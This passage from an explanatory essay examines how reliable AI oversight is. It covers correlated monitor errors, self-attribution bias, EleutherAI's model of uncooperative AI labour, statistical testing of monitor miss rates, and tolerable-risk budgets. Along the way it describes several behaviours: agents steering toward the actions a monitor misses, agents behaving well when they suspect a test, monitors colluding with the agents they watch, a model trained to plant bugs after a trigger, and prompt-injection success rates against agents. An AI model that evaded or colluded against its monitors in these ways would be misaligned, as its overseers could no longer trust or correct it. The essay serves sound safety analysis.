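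The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed (six of 116). If the misses had been independent, the testers and classifier together would have missed 9.5% of the commands, and the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, though the evidence is weaker if the study reused a small number of commands. Some of the commands probably looked harmless to both people and software.

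Most of the disappointing result comes from how little the testers caught, since even full independence would have removed only 1.5 percentage points. It therefore says little about a reviewer who reads carefully. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula that helps to estimate what such a reviewer could add:

$$q_{\text{both}} = q_1q_2 + \rho\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)\,q_2(1-q_2)}$$

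Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two overseers' misses, which is zero if the misses are independent. For two equally reliable overseers with a small $q$, $\rho$ nearly equals $\beta$. The counts from Anthropic's study give a $\rho$ of about 0.09. With the same correlation, adding a reviewer who misses one dangerous action in ten would lower the joint miss rate to 1.9%, or about 190 misses a year instead of 1,100.

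That is a large improvement, but for a careful reviewer the correlation might be lower if they investigate what a script does, or higher if only the most deceptive commands still fool them. The testers also judged the commands without seeing a classifier's verdict. People who know that software has already approved an action may read it less carefully.

Using one overseer to grade another can also understate how much the second one misses. The classifier caught 137 of the 143 commands that testers caught, or 96%. A company that tested it only on those commands would estimate a miss rate of 4%, when the true rate was 11%. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported, but the monitor may still have missed cases that employees missed too.

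### When the monitor and the agent share a model

Only software can review 50,000 actions an hour, so people cannot be the second layer of oversight for most of a fast agent's actions. AI overseers can also work in parallel, which lets an operator add monitoring capacity as the number of agents grows.

A monitor built on the same model as the agent may have the same blind spots. If the agent misunderstands what a user has authorised, the monitor may misunderstand it in the same way. If the model has aims of its own, the monitor might also recognise the agent's misconduct and choose not to report it.

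Readers raised this objection when OpenAI disclosed that it was monitoring its internal coding agents with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model. An OpenAI researcher who works on the system agreed that the company needs to watch for collusion and measure it, but still preferred to rely mainly on the strongest models, partly because the misbehaviour OpenAI mostly sees is an excessive focus on finishing the task. OpenAI also checks every session several times with different monitors, including older models. This is sensible, though an older model from the same company may share much of its training data with the newer one. A small model trained on a larger one's outputs may also inherit its faults.

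Experiments show that how an action is presented to a monitor can matter as much as which model the monitor runs on. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions for risk or correctness. Each action appeared either in a new conversation as material from a user or as something the model itself had just done. The models judged their own actions more leniently. In one test, they were five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's planted instructions. In another, they ranked working code above broken code 99% of the time in a new conversation but 89% when they graded it in the same reply that produced it.

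Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself cause the bias, and more time to reason did not remove it. A monitor that uses the agent's own model should therefore start from a fresh conversation, as a separate program. Khullar and colleagues warn that a test with a fixed set of examples can make a self-monitoring agent look more reliable than it is, because the bias is strongest for actions the model has just produced.

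### Models from different developers

Using a monitor from another company reduces shared mistakes less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

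Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Models that graded other models' answers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even stronger agreement in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Possible reasons include overlapping internet training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture.

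Such overlap limits what a large panel can achieve. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts the average correlation $\bar\rho$ among $k$ judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

Nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.39 on a language-reasoning task, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which covers product labelling, 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel beat every individual judge.

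Instead of following the majority, a panel could let any one judge stop an error. Kohli's nine judges would then have let through errors on the 51 of 1,000 items that they all got wrong, compared with 282 for the best judge alone. Independent judges would have let through fewer than 1 in 1,000. The rule would also interrupt a great deal of work, because all nine judges gave the same answer on only 319 items. Even on these, 9% of the answers were wrong.

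Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 models and counted joint misses, where both models accepted the same false claim. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the joint miss rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgements, the joint miss rate rose slightly. Correlation accounted for only about half of the joint misses in these experiments, and the rest came from how often each model was wrong.

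Correlation matters more as overseers become more reliable. If two monitors each miss 1% and their correlation is 0.36, they jointly miss 0.37%, nearly all of it because of the correlation. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would cut joint misses by about a quarter. An operator should therefore choose accurate monitors first and pay more attention to diversity as the monitors improve. None of these studies used dangerous agent actions, so the correlations may be different for those.

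### Different information, methods and rules

Overseers are less likely to fail together if they see different information. Most of the out-of-scope actions in Yang and colleagues' permission tests broke rules that the checker had never seen, so a second checker with the same material would not have helped, no matter who built it. A checker that could look up who owned each file might have caught them.

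Anthropic has similarly given its classifier more information. Before a command that could discard unsaved code changes, the classifier now receives the project's current state. Before an upload, it checks whether the destination is public or private. A separate program screens incoming web pages and files for planted instructions, while the classifier examines the agent's outgoing commands. An attack has to get past the screening program, the agent's own training and the classifier.

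Trajectory Labs tested these defences for Anthropic with 720 attack attempts on each of several models. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without extra safeguards, so the test shows little about how much the added layers help. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time when it had full access and 5.8% of the time when an automatic reviewer checked its actions, so the reviewer let through about three in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

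Switching to a different method of reading a model does not guarantee that overseers' errors will be independent. Gorbett and colleagues compared models' written verdicts with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Pairs of probes jointly accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for pairs of written verdicts. The improvement came entirely from the probes' greater accuracy, and their errors were at least as correlated with each other as those of the written verdicts. The comparison does not show how well a probe and a written verdict would work together, the combination an operator would probably want.

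Fixed rules and learned judgement fail in very different ways. A payment limit only compares two numbers, so a misleading explanation cannot get a larger payment through. But a rule can miss cases its author did not anticipate, such as a file of customer records with a harmless name. A classifier may recognise the records, but it can misread an ambiguous instruction as the user's consent to upload them. A network rule that blocks connections to unknown servers would still stop that upload.

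Two safeguards are independent only if one can still work when the other fails. Auto mode has "hard deny" rules for actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, that the classifier should never approve even if the user asks. These rules address one common error, mistaken consent. But a rule that the classifier applies itself is not a second layer, because the classifier still has to recognise that an action would leak a secret.

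Approval rules can also remove layers of oversight. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically approved some shell commands, and many of these rules allowed practically any command. In manual mode, the commands a rule covers skip the reviewer. Auto mode sets aside the broadest rules; if it didn't, a single careless setting would bypass both overseers.

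### EleutherAI's model of the oversight race

AI systems increasingly help build the monitors that oversee later AI systems. This is another possible common cause of failure, because unreliable AI systems may introduce flaws into every monitor they help build. In 2026 the research group EleutherAI published a mathematical model of this dependence, written mainly by David Johnston.

The model divides the AI labour that goes into building future AI into two pools. Cooperative labour improves oversight and tends to produce more cooperative labour. Uncooperative labour evades oversight and tends to produce more of its own kind. Some cooperative work also produces uncooperative behaviour by accident, which the model calls leakage. The share of misbehaviour that developers can observe is

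$$O = \frac{M}{M+E}$$

where $M$ is the accumulated stock of monitoring methods and $E$ is the stock of ways in which misbehaviour escapes notice. People and cooperative AI add to $M$. Uncooperative AI adds to $E$, which also grows as AI systems become larger and more complex.

Let $w$ be the uncooperative share of AI labour, $L$ the leakage, $\kappa$ the rate at which uncooperative labour reproduces relative to cooperative labour, and $O_{\text{fix}}$ the share of misbehaviour that developers have both observed and learned to fix. The uncooperative part of new production is

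$$F_u = (1-O_{\text{fix}})(L+\kappa w)$$

and $w$ moves towards the fraction of all new production that $F_u$ represents. The model measures time by the growth of AI labour, so faster AI progress brings the same outcome sooner without changing it.

In the central estimate, $w$ starts at 5%, developers observe half of all misbehaviour, 6.2% of cooperative work leaks, and the two pools reproduce equally well. The uncooperative share eventually settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk. At that level, leakage and reproduction together add about 0.30 units of uncooperative labour for each unit of existing AI labour. By then developers can fix only 19% of misbehaviour, down from 28% at the start, which leaves 0.24 units. Total production is 0.96 units because filters discard some of the work. The uncooperative share stays at 25% because 0.24 is a quarter of 0.96.

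The share crosses 10% when AI contributes about ten times as much as people to AI development, roughly 1.4 years after the two contributions are equal. EleutherAI expects no single moment when people hand over control. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as changing them one at a time shows.

| Change from the central estimate | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| None | About 25% |
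| Half as much leakage | About 10% or less |
| Uncooperative labour reproduces more than 30% less effectively | Below 10% |
| Three times as much monitoring effort | Below 10% |
| Known problems fixed six times as fast | Below 10% |
| Only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself | About 1.5% |

Faster fixing alone cannot bring the share of uncooperative labour below about 8%, because developers can fix only what they have observed. Under slightly more pessimistic assumptions, uncooperative labour takes over completely. When EleutherAI drew the uncertain values at random, the share stayed below 10% in 35% of cases, or in 20% to 29% of cases when leakage and reproduction also varied over time.

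Monitoring results give only a partial warning. Overall, 35% of the paths in the sample end well. That share is 60% among paths where observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's at the point when AI and people contribute equally, and 29% among paths where it is higher. But for every path that ends well, the sample contains one that ends badly and whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good path's throughout, so low observed misbehaviour cannot prove that oversight is working.

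EleutherAI acknowledges the model's weaknesses, the most important of which is that it assumes all of today's misbehaviour reproduces itself in later systems. This is not true now, and the last row of the table shows how much depends on that assumption. EleutherAI expects misbehaviour to become better at reproducing itself, but has no measurement of how quickly. It also acknowledges that it has no strong reason for its assumption that uncooperative labour is twice as productive at evasion as cooperative labour is at monitoring.

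The model's other simplifications also make its 25% figure a poor forecast. It holds leakage and reproduction constant, and it assumes that developers never suppress cooperative work by mistake, so it leaves out the harm from false alarms. It is also less reliable once the uncooperative share is large, because the two pools might then compete directly or companies might move resources to safety.

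The model predicts that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in the same old AI system, and scores in Anthropic's system cards do tend to rise in this way. This only weakly supports the rest of the model, since almost any improvement in auditing would produce the same rise.

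## Testing whether a claimed reliability is real

Suppose a developer claims that its monitor misses fewer than one dangerous action in 10,000, and the evidence is a test in which the monitor caught all 500 dangerous actions. A monitor that missed one in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of the same perfect score, so the developer needs a much larger test to support the claim.

### The rule of three

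If an overseer misses each dangerous action with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that it catches all $n$ actions in a test is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $q$ is the value at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 95% confidence, a claim that $q$ is below $10^{-4}$ therefore needs about 30,000 dangerous test actions with no miss. For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces the 3. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) applies the same rule to the upper limit of each safety integrity level, both per demand and per hour.

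| SIL | PFD below | Demands without a failure | PFH below | Hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-1}$ | 30 | $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 |
| 2 | $10^{-2}$ | 300 | $10^{-6}$ | 3 million |
| 3 | $10^{-3}$ | 3,000 | $10^{-7}$ | 30 million |
| 4 | $10^{-4}$ | 30,000 | $10^{-8}$ | 300 million |

An overseer has to be much better than the claim to pass such a test reliably. If its true $q$ is $10^{-4}$, it has only a 5% chance of catching all 30,000 actions. For a 90% chance, its true $q$ can be no higher than about 3.5 in a million. A tester can decide in advance to allow one or two misses, but then needs a larger sample of about 47,000 actions for one miss or 63,000 for two. Nobody may change the overseer during the test.

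### Zero successes in 720 attacks

When Trajectory Labs attacked three Claude models running in auto mode, none of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the success rate at 3/720, or 0.4%. But Anthropic explains that the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If an attack that fails once will nearly always fail again, the repeats add almost no information, so the effective sample size is about 72 and the upper bound rises to about 4%. For 10,000 similar attacks, that raises the upper bound from 42 successes to about 400.

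The result cannot show which bound is right, because with no successes we cannot tell whether they would cluster in a few scenarios. Another test suggests that the answer lies between the two bounds. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the figures would have been 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The first ten attempts were therefore close to independent, but more than a third of the attacks had still not succeeded after 100, probably because some situations are much harder to exploit than others.

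Any bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who tuned them against current models might do better. For Claude Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on, but 2.0% within 15 attempts on a more general Gray Swan test. Even without the Gray Swan result, zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%.

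### Why testing cannot reach the highest levels

A required failure rate can be so low that testing would take too long to confirm it. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers an aircraft computer whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than $10^{-9}$. Its average time to failure has to be about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Even if testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

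Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a perfect run. If the tester starts with no idea of the failure rate and the system runs for $t_0$ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, so a tester who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion.

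Fixing each fault as it appears improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the rest take longer to find. In one command and control system, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

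A miss probability of $10^{-4}$ is much easier to test for. If an automated monitor takes two seconds to judge an action, one copy can judge 30,000 in 17 hours. Butler and Finelli allow for an exception when a system can be tested much faster than it receives inputs in use. If it receives ten inputs a second and testers can check it no faster, testing to the aircraft target would take over a million years. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same target would take 16 months. They did not think this would help with flight control, where inputs arrive many times a second. Dangerous actions by AI agents are still rare enough that an operator can test a monitor on them much faster than they occur in use.

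The classic argument does apply to $p$, the chance that an action ends in serious harm. At a thousandfold speedup, the example agent needs a $p$ of $10^{-11}$ to keep its yearly risk at 0.1%. To demonstrate this directly, the operator would have to watch 300 billion actions pass without serious harm, which would take 3,000 years.

Testing the three factors of $p$ separately takes far fewer trials. Suppose the operator wants to show that at most one action in 100,000 is dangerous, that at most one dangerous action in 100 is missed, and that at most one miss in 10,000 causes serious harm. By the rule of three, that takes 300,000 ordinary actions with nothing dangerous among them, 300 planted dangerous actions with none missed, and 30,000 simulated misses with no serious harm. The operator can then be at least 85% confident that all three bounds hold. But the operator is also relying on the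 multiplication, and the product will be too low if the actions that are hardest to spot also do the most damage. Littlewood and Strigini give a similar warning about calculating a system's reliability from its parts, since the calculation assumes that the parts interact as the designer intended.

### Failure-free hours

An engineer can also argue that a product is "proven in use", meaning that its service record is long and clean enough to trust. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, examine this argument for AI under IEC 61508. They put the minimum at 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, or about 340 and 34,000 years for a single copy running continuously. They consider these totals hard to reach in practice and recommend that assessors analyse the AI model itself.

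Their figure for SIL 1, 3 million hours, is ten times the 300,000 in Ladkin's table. The same two engineers had used 300,000 five years earlier, in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015). The difference probably comes from the width of the SIL 1 band, which runs from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ failures per hour. Running 300,000 hours without a failure shows that the rate is below the top of the band, and 3 million hours shows that it is below the bottom. The SIL 4 figure of 300 million hours corresponds to the top of its band, so the later paper's figures for SIL 1 and SIL 4 follow different rules.

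Hours are a poor measure of experience for an overseer that acts only on demand. In 300,000 hours at human pace, the example agent makes about 340 demands, so a record with no failures would put $q$ below 0.9%. At a thousandfold speedup, it makes about 340,000 demands in the same time, and the same record would put $q$ below 0.0009%. Ladkin also requires that someone detected and recorded every failure, a condition that AI oversight rarely meets.

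### Planted cases

Airports test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags, so that supervisors know which ones a screener missed. An operator can similarly plant dangerous actions among an agent's real ones, as long as the planted actions cannot run.

A large set of planted actions measures $q$, while a small, steady supply reveals a latent fault soon after it appears. Since a fault that disables the overseer lasts half a test interval on average, an operator who faces $\delta$ demands a year and wants each fault to let through an average of only $M$ dangerous actions should test at intervals of

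$$\tau = \frac{2M}{\delta}$$

With $M=1$, the operator of the example agent should plant an action every 73 days at human pace and every 1.75 hours at a thousandfold speedup. Both schedules plant one action for every 20,000 real ones. Scheduling tests by the number of actions is simpler than scheduling them by the calendar, because the testing then speeds up with the agent.

Many faults affect only one kind of action. If there are 50 equally common kinds, the operator can test them in turn without planting more actions overall. The operator then tests each kind only once in a million actions, but a fault confined to one kind also lets through only a fiftieth as many dangerous actions in a given time as a fault affecting every kind.

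Planting works less well with people, because the planted actions have to be about as rare as real ones or reviewers will start to expect them. If one prompt in 1,000 is a plant, a reviewer has to read 300,000 prompts to see 300 plants. At 50 prompts an hour, that takes three years of full-time work, and catching every plant would show only that $q$ is below 1%.

With software, the quality of the test becomes the main difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their argument after 18 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that fast, cheap computers had made very long tests feasible. The doubts were now about the test equipment and the "oracle", which decides whether each answer is right. Suppose one in 1,000 of the 30,000 "dangerous" actions in a test is actually harmless. An overseer that judged every action correctly would then appear to miss 30, ten times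 as many as expected with a $q$ of $10^{-4}$. The test actions also need to vary. A language model can write 30,000 dangerous commands in a day, but if they are rewordings of 300 ideas, the bound on $q$ may be closer to 1% than to 0.01%.

The test conditions also have to match real use, and perhaps nobody knows which ones matter. Ladkin describes developers who assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite positioning. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

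### When the version changes

Evidence from real use accumulates faster when agents act faster. The example agent would take 3,000 years to make 30,000 demands at human pace and three years at a thousandfold speedup. But few AI products stay the same for three years.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, say that a reliability figure applies only to the version that was tested, so the test must be repeated for each new version. Schäbe and Braband generally treat even a program with a bug fix as a different component. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), a proven-in-use argument, which relies on a program's operating history, requires exactly the same compiled program throughout, and IEC 61508 calls for a record of a year or more.

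If a company replaces its monitor every two months, each version screens about 1,700 real dangerous actions at the thousandfold speedup. Even if someone checked them all and found no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate would still be 0.18%. The company would do better to run its full set of planted actions on every new version before installing it.

A new agent can also make the evidence out of date, even if the monitor stays the same, because the new agent may attempt a different mix of dangerous actions. The software that shut down on the first Ariane 5 flight came from Ariane 4, whose flight path had never produced numbers large enough to cause the shutdown. Schäbe and Braband use the case to show that a change of environment can invalidate a good record.

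The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of its faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so the fault did not show up in the machine's early record. A faster agent could expose a monitor's faults in a similar way, for instance by sending a second command before the monitor has recorded the effects of the first.

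Old versions still provide some evidence about new ones. Littlewood and Strigini consider a developer whose last $n$ products all met their targets. If the products are similar and the tester started with no opinion, the chance that the next one will also succeed is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After ten good versions, the eleventh still has a one in 12 chance of falling short. That is a reason to test it, and the chance is far too high to support a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000 actions.

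### Systematic faults

These calculations all treat misses as random, but many engineers object that software faults are systematic, meaning that a program with a given fault fails whenever the same circumstances recur. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) point out that the standards apply their target probabilities only to random hardware faults. They add that machine learning models misclassify between one in ten and one in 1,000 inputs on common tasks, which is far short of SIL 4.

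Daniels and Tudor describe a program that counts its own runs and fails when the counter overflows. It works correctly 65,535 times, and a tester who had watched every run would be very confident in it, but the next run is certain to fail. Similarly, a program that mishandles 29 February could run for almost four years before failing. The aviation software standard DO-178C does not let engineers assign software a failure rate based on how carefully they developed it.

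*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* answers that a program may always fail on a particular input, but if that input arrives at random, so do the failures. Schäbe and Braband support this with a theorem. When a program has many independent faults, each rarely triggered, and its surroundings stay statistically the same, the failures together behave like a random process with a constant rate. The theorem doesn't cover the counter and the leap-year bug because time or repeated use triggers them, not random inputs.

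Treating failures as random suits an AI monitor built on a language model better than it suits most software. When Claude Code's checker judged the same out-of-scope actions repeatedly, it missed a different number each time, so part of its error is random even when the input is fixed. Braband and Schäbe would accordingly count an AI system's errors as random failures and give them a share of the failure budget that the standard sets for hardware. But a monitor can also have faults that do not vary, such as never having been given the rule that an action breaks.

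### Agents that choose their moment

A monitor's average miss rate, $q$, understates the risk if the agent selects its dangerous actions to get past the monitor. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of dangerous action, and the monitor misses 1% of nine kinds and 60% of the tenth. Its average $q$ is 6.9%. An agent that has learned which kind the monitor misses most often will use only that one, raising $q$ to 60% without any change to the monitor.

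If an agent behaves well whenever it suspects a test, tests will make its dangerous fraction $f$ look too low. Planted actions avoid this problem because the tester writes them, not the agent, but they measure only the overseer. If the overseer is a model that can recognise planted actions, its $q$ will look too low as well.

Daniels and Tudor describe a similar problem in security, where an attacker can hide a function in a program and set it to run only after a particular trigger. The program may work normally for years, and no statistics from those years will reveal the hidden function. The model that Anthropic trained to plant bugs behaved this way, planting them only after several sessions with the same memory file.

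Testers can respond by setting a separate bound for each kind of action instead of one bound on the average. To be 95% confident that $q$ is below $10^{-4}$ for all ten kinds at once, they would need about 53,000 clean tests of each, or 530,000 in total. The bound would then hold however the agent chose among those ten. If the agent discovered an eleventh kind that the testers had missed, the bound would not cover it.

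### Guards, bounds and worst cases

Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), argue that testing alone can support only modest claims. Stronger claims also require understanding how a system works, which they consider infeasible for AI at present. They therefore recommend trusting the AI components as little as possible and surrounding them with simpler "guards" that engineers can understand and verify. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they criticise corporate and national AI safety frameworks for relying on weak evidence such as red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They say it "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse" when developers then correct problems by adjusting the same AI model.

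Passing a test is much stronger evidence when the testers understand the system. Suppose engineers have examined a simple guard, such as a payment limit, and are 95% sure that it has no faults. If it then passes $n$ tests, the chance that it will pass another $10n$ is at least 96%, however often a faulty version would fail. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a chance of only 9% for a tester with no prior knowledge. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using this advantage to deploy a system in stages, running a small number of copies for a year and adding more if the record is clean. An operator could raise an agent's speed in similar stages.

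Every published test in which harmful or out-of-scope actions reached a language model monitor found that it missed some, so nobody could be 95% sure that such a monitor has no faults. A simple guard, however, cannot determine whether a user meant to authorise a deletion. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that some guards have to use AI to interpret their surroundings, and they would protect those guards with further, simpler ones.

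Other engineers defend the use of numbers even where the evidence is weak. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, accepts that measuring software reliability is not always practical, but warns that a developer who merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini say that people who disagree about which safety practices work best are disagreeing about how often accidents will happen, so they need probabilities to settle it. Littlewood and Strigini also count it as a benefit if the calculation shows little ground for confidence before a system enters service.

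Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that some uncertainty about any such claim is inevitable and that engineers should treat it formally. For an AI overseer, an operator can do this with a worst-case assumption. Suppose tests put $q$ at $10^{-4}$ for ordinary mistakes, but the operator cannot rule out that a share $z$ of dangerous actions are deliberate attempts to evade the overseer, and assumes that all of those succeed. The overall miss probability is then at most

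$$(1-z)\,q + z$$

With $z$ at 1%, this is about 1.01%, so 101 out of 10,000 demands a year would get through, and 100 of those would be deliberate. Another 300,000 tests with ordinary mistakes could barely lower that number. The operator would gain more from limits that hold even when the overseer misses everything, such as payment caps and protected backups.

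## Setting a tolerable risk and working out the oversight budget

Payment caps, backups and monitors never bring the risk to zero, so an operator has to decide what rate of serious harm to tolerate. That rate determines the oversight budget, which specifies how reliable the monitor must be, how many hours people must spend on review, how quickly someone must respond and how fast the agent may run.

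### How industries choose a tolerable risk

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay published in December 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains how a refinery makes this decision. MIRI studies the dangers of superintelligent AI. The essay's author used to assess risks at ExxonMobil and writes in a personal capacity.

Refinery engineers estimate the yearly probability of each possible accident, usually to the nearest power of ten. They sort the consequences into bands, such as first aid, hospital treatment, long-term disability and death, and plot the accidents on a grid called a risk matrix. Risks in some areas of the grid are unacceptable. Managers may tolerate a risk just inside such an area while they schedule repairs, but they can shut down the whole plant over a much higher one. For purely financial risks, they look for the repairs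 that save the most money per dollar spent.

The essay gives three examples of risks that people have been willing to take.

| Activity | Highest risk accepted | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Running a refinery | About 1 in 10,000 of a single death, from any one source | Year |
| NASA crewed spaceflight | 1 in 270 of killing the crew | Mission |
| Building the first atomic bomb | 3 in a million of igniting the atmosphere | Project |

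The refinery figure is very rough and close to an average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash. NASA's limit applies to people who know the danger and accept it, and the actual failure rate of crewed launches has been nearer 1%. The last figure comes from the physicist Arthur Compton, who decided he would leave the bomb project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was any higher.

A limit set per mission or per hazard can allow a much higher total risk. An agency that flew three missions a year at NASA's limit would accept about a 1 in 90 yearly chance of losing a crew. A refinery with 20 hazards, each at the limit of one expected death every 10,000 years, could expect one death every 500 years. The tolerable chance also depends on how many people could die. A company that accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death on site would not accept the same chance of poisoning a nearby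 city.

The target for the example agent is one serious harm in 1,000 years. That may be reasonable if "serious harm" means an expensive loss of data. If it means a death, the target allows deaths ten times as often as the refinery's limit does.

### Dividing the risk among safeguards

Once engineers have a tolerable frequency, they estimate how often the harm would happen with the existing safeguards. As Jahanian explains, the gap between the two figures gives the target for a new safeguard. For an AI overseer, this is

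$$q_{\text{target}} = \frac{H_{\text{tol}}}{D \times g \times q_{\text{other}}}$$

where $H_{\text{tol}}$ is the tolerable number of serious harms a year, $D$ is the number of demands a year, $g$ is the share of misses that cause serious harm, and $q_{\text{other}}$ is the chance that all the other safeguards miss too. At a thousandfold speedup with no other safeguard, the target is 0.001/(10,000 × 0.001), or $10^{-4}$. A fixed rule that independently stops nine in ten dangerous actions would relax it to $10^{-3}$. If the two share causes of failure, the operator has to measure how often both miss the same action.

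An organisation also has to divide its tolerable risk among its agents. If a company tolerates one serious harm in 1,000 years overall and runs 20 fleets like the example at a thousandfold speedup, an equal split allows each fleet one serious harm in 20,000 years. The target for each overseer is then $5 \times 10^{-6}$, which is stricter than the $10^{-5}$ that the draft third edition of IEC 61508 allows to be claimed for a single system.

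Harms of different severity need separate limits. Jahanian describes two ways to compare risks with what is tolerable. One checks each band of severity separately, and the other multiplies each frequency by its severity and compares the totals. Comparing totals can miss an excess of severe losses. Suppose a company tolerates ten losses of 1,000 dollars a year and one loss of 10 million dollars in 1,000 years, an average of 20,000 dollars a year. An agent that causes two small losses a year and a large one every 667 years averages only about 17,000 dollars a year. Its total is within the limit, although its large losses are 50% more frequent than the company tolerates.

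### Whether AI companies have published a figure

Refinery engineers tell managers both the inherent risk, which is the risk without any safeguards, and the residual risk, which remains after all the planned safeguards are in place. The MIRI essay says its author knew of no major AI lab that had published anything like a concrete estimate of its residual risk.

That still appears true in December 2026, although the labs now publish much more about risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that the company's deployed models would take misaligned actions leading to catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing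 recent cybersecurity incidents.

The August assessment comes close to calculating the risk. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post about it, explains that Anthropic splits the main part of the risk into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that shows up across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each, it multiplies the chance that the misalignment exists, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm safeguards would fail to prevent. But Anthropic rates these factors in words, from "very low" to "high", so the result is imprecise. If "low" can mean anything from one in ten to one in 1,000, the product of two low probabilities could be anywhere from one in 100 to one in a million.

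The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that the multiplication is true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. Much of Anthropic's argument also depends on its belief that models could not do much harm in secret, so that a lack of observed misconduct is good evidence of safety. That evidence is only as good as Anthropic's ability to detect misconduct, and thezvi objects that Anthropic failed to notice unintended internet access in its own cybersecurity tests until OpenAI's incident prompted a review.

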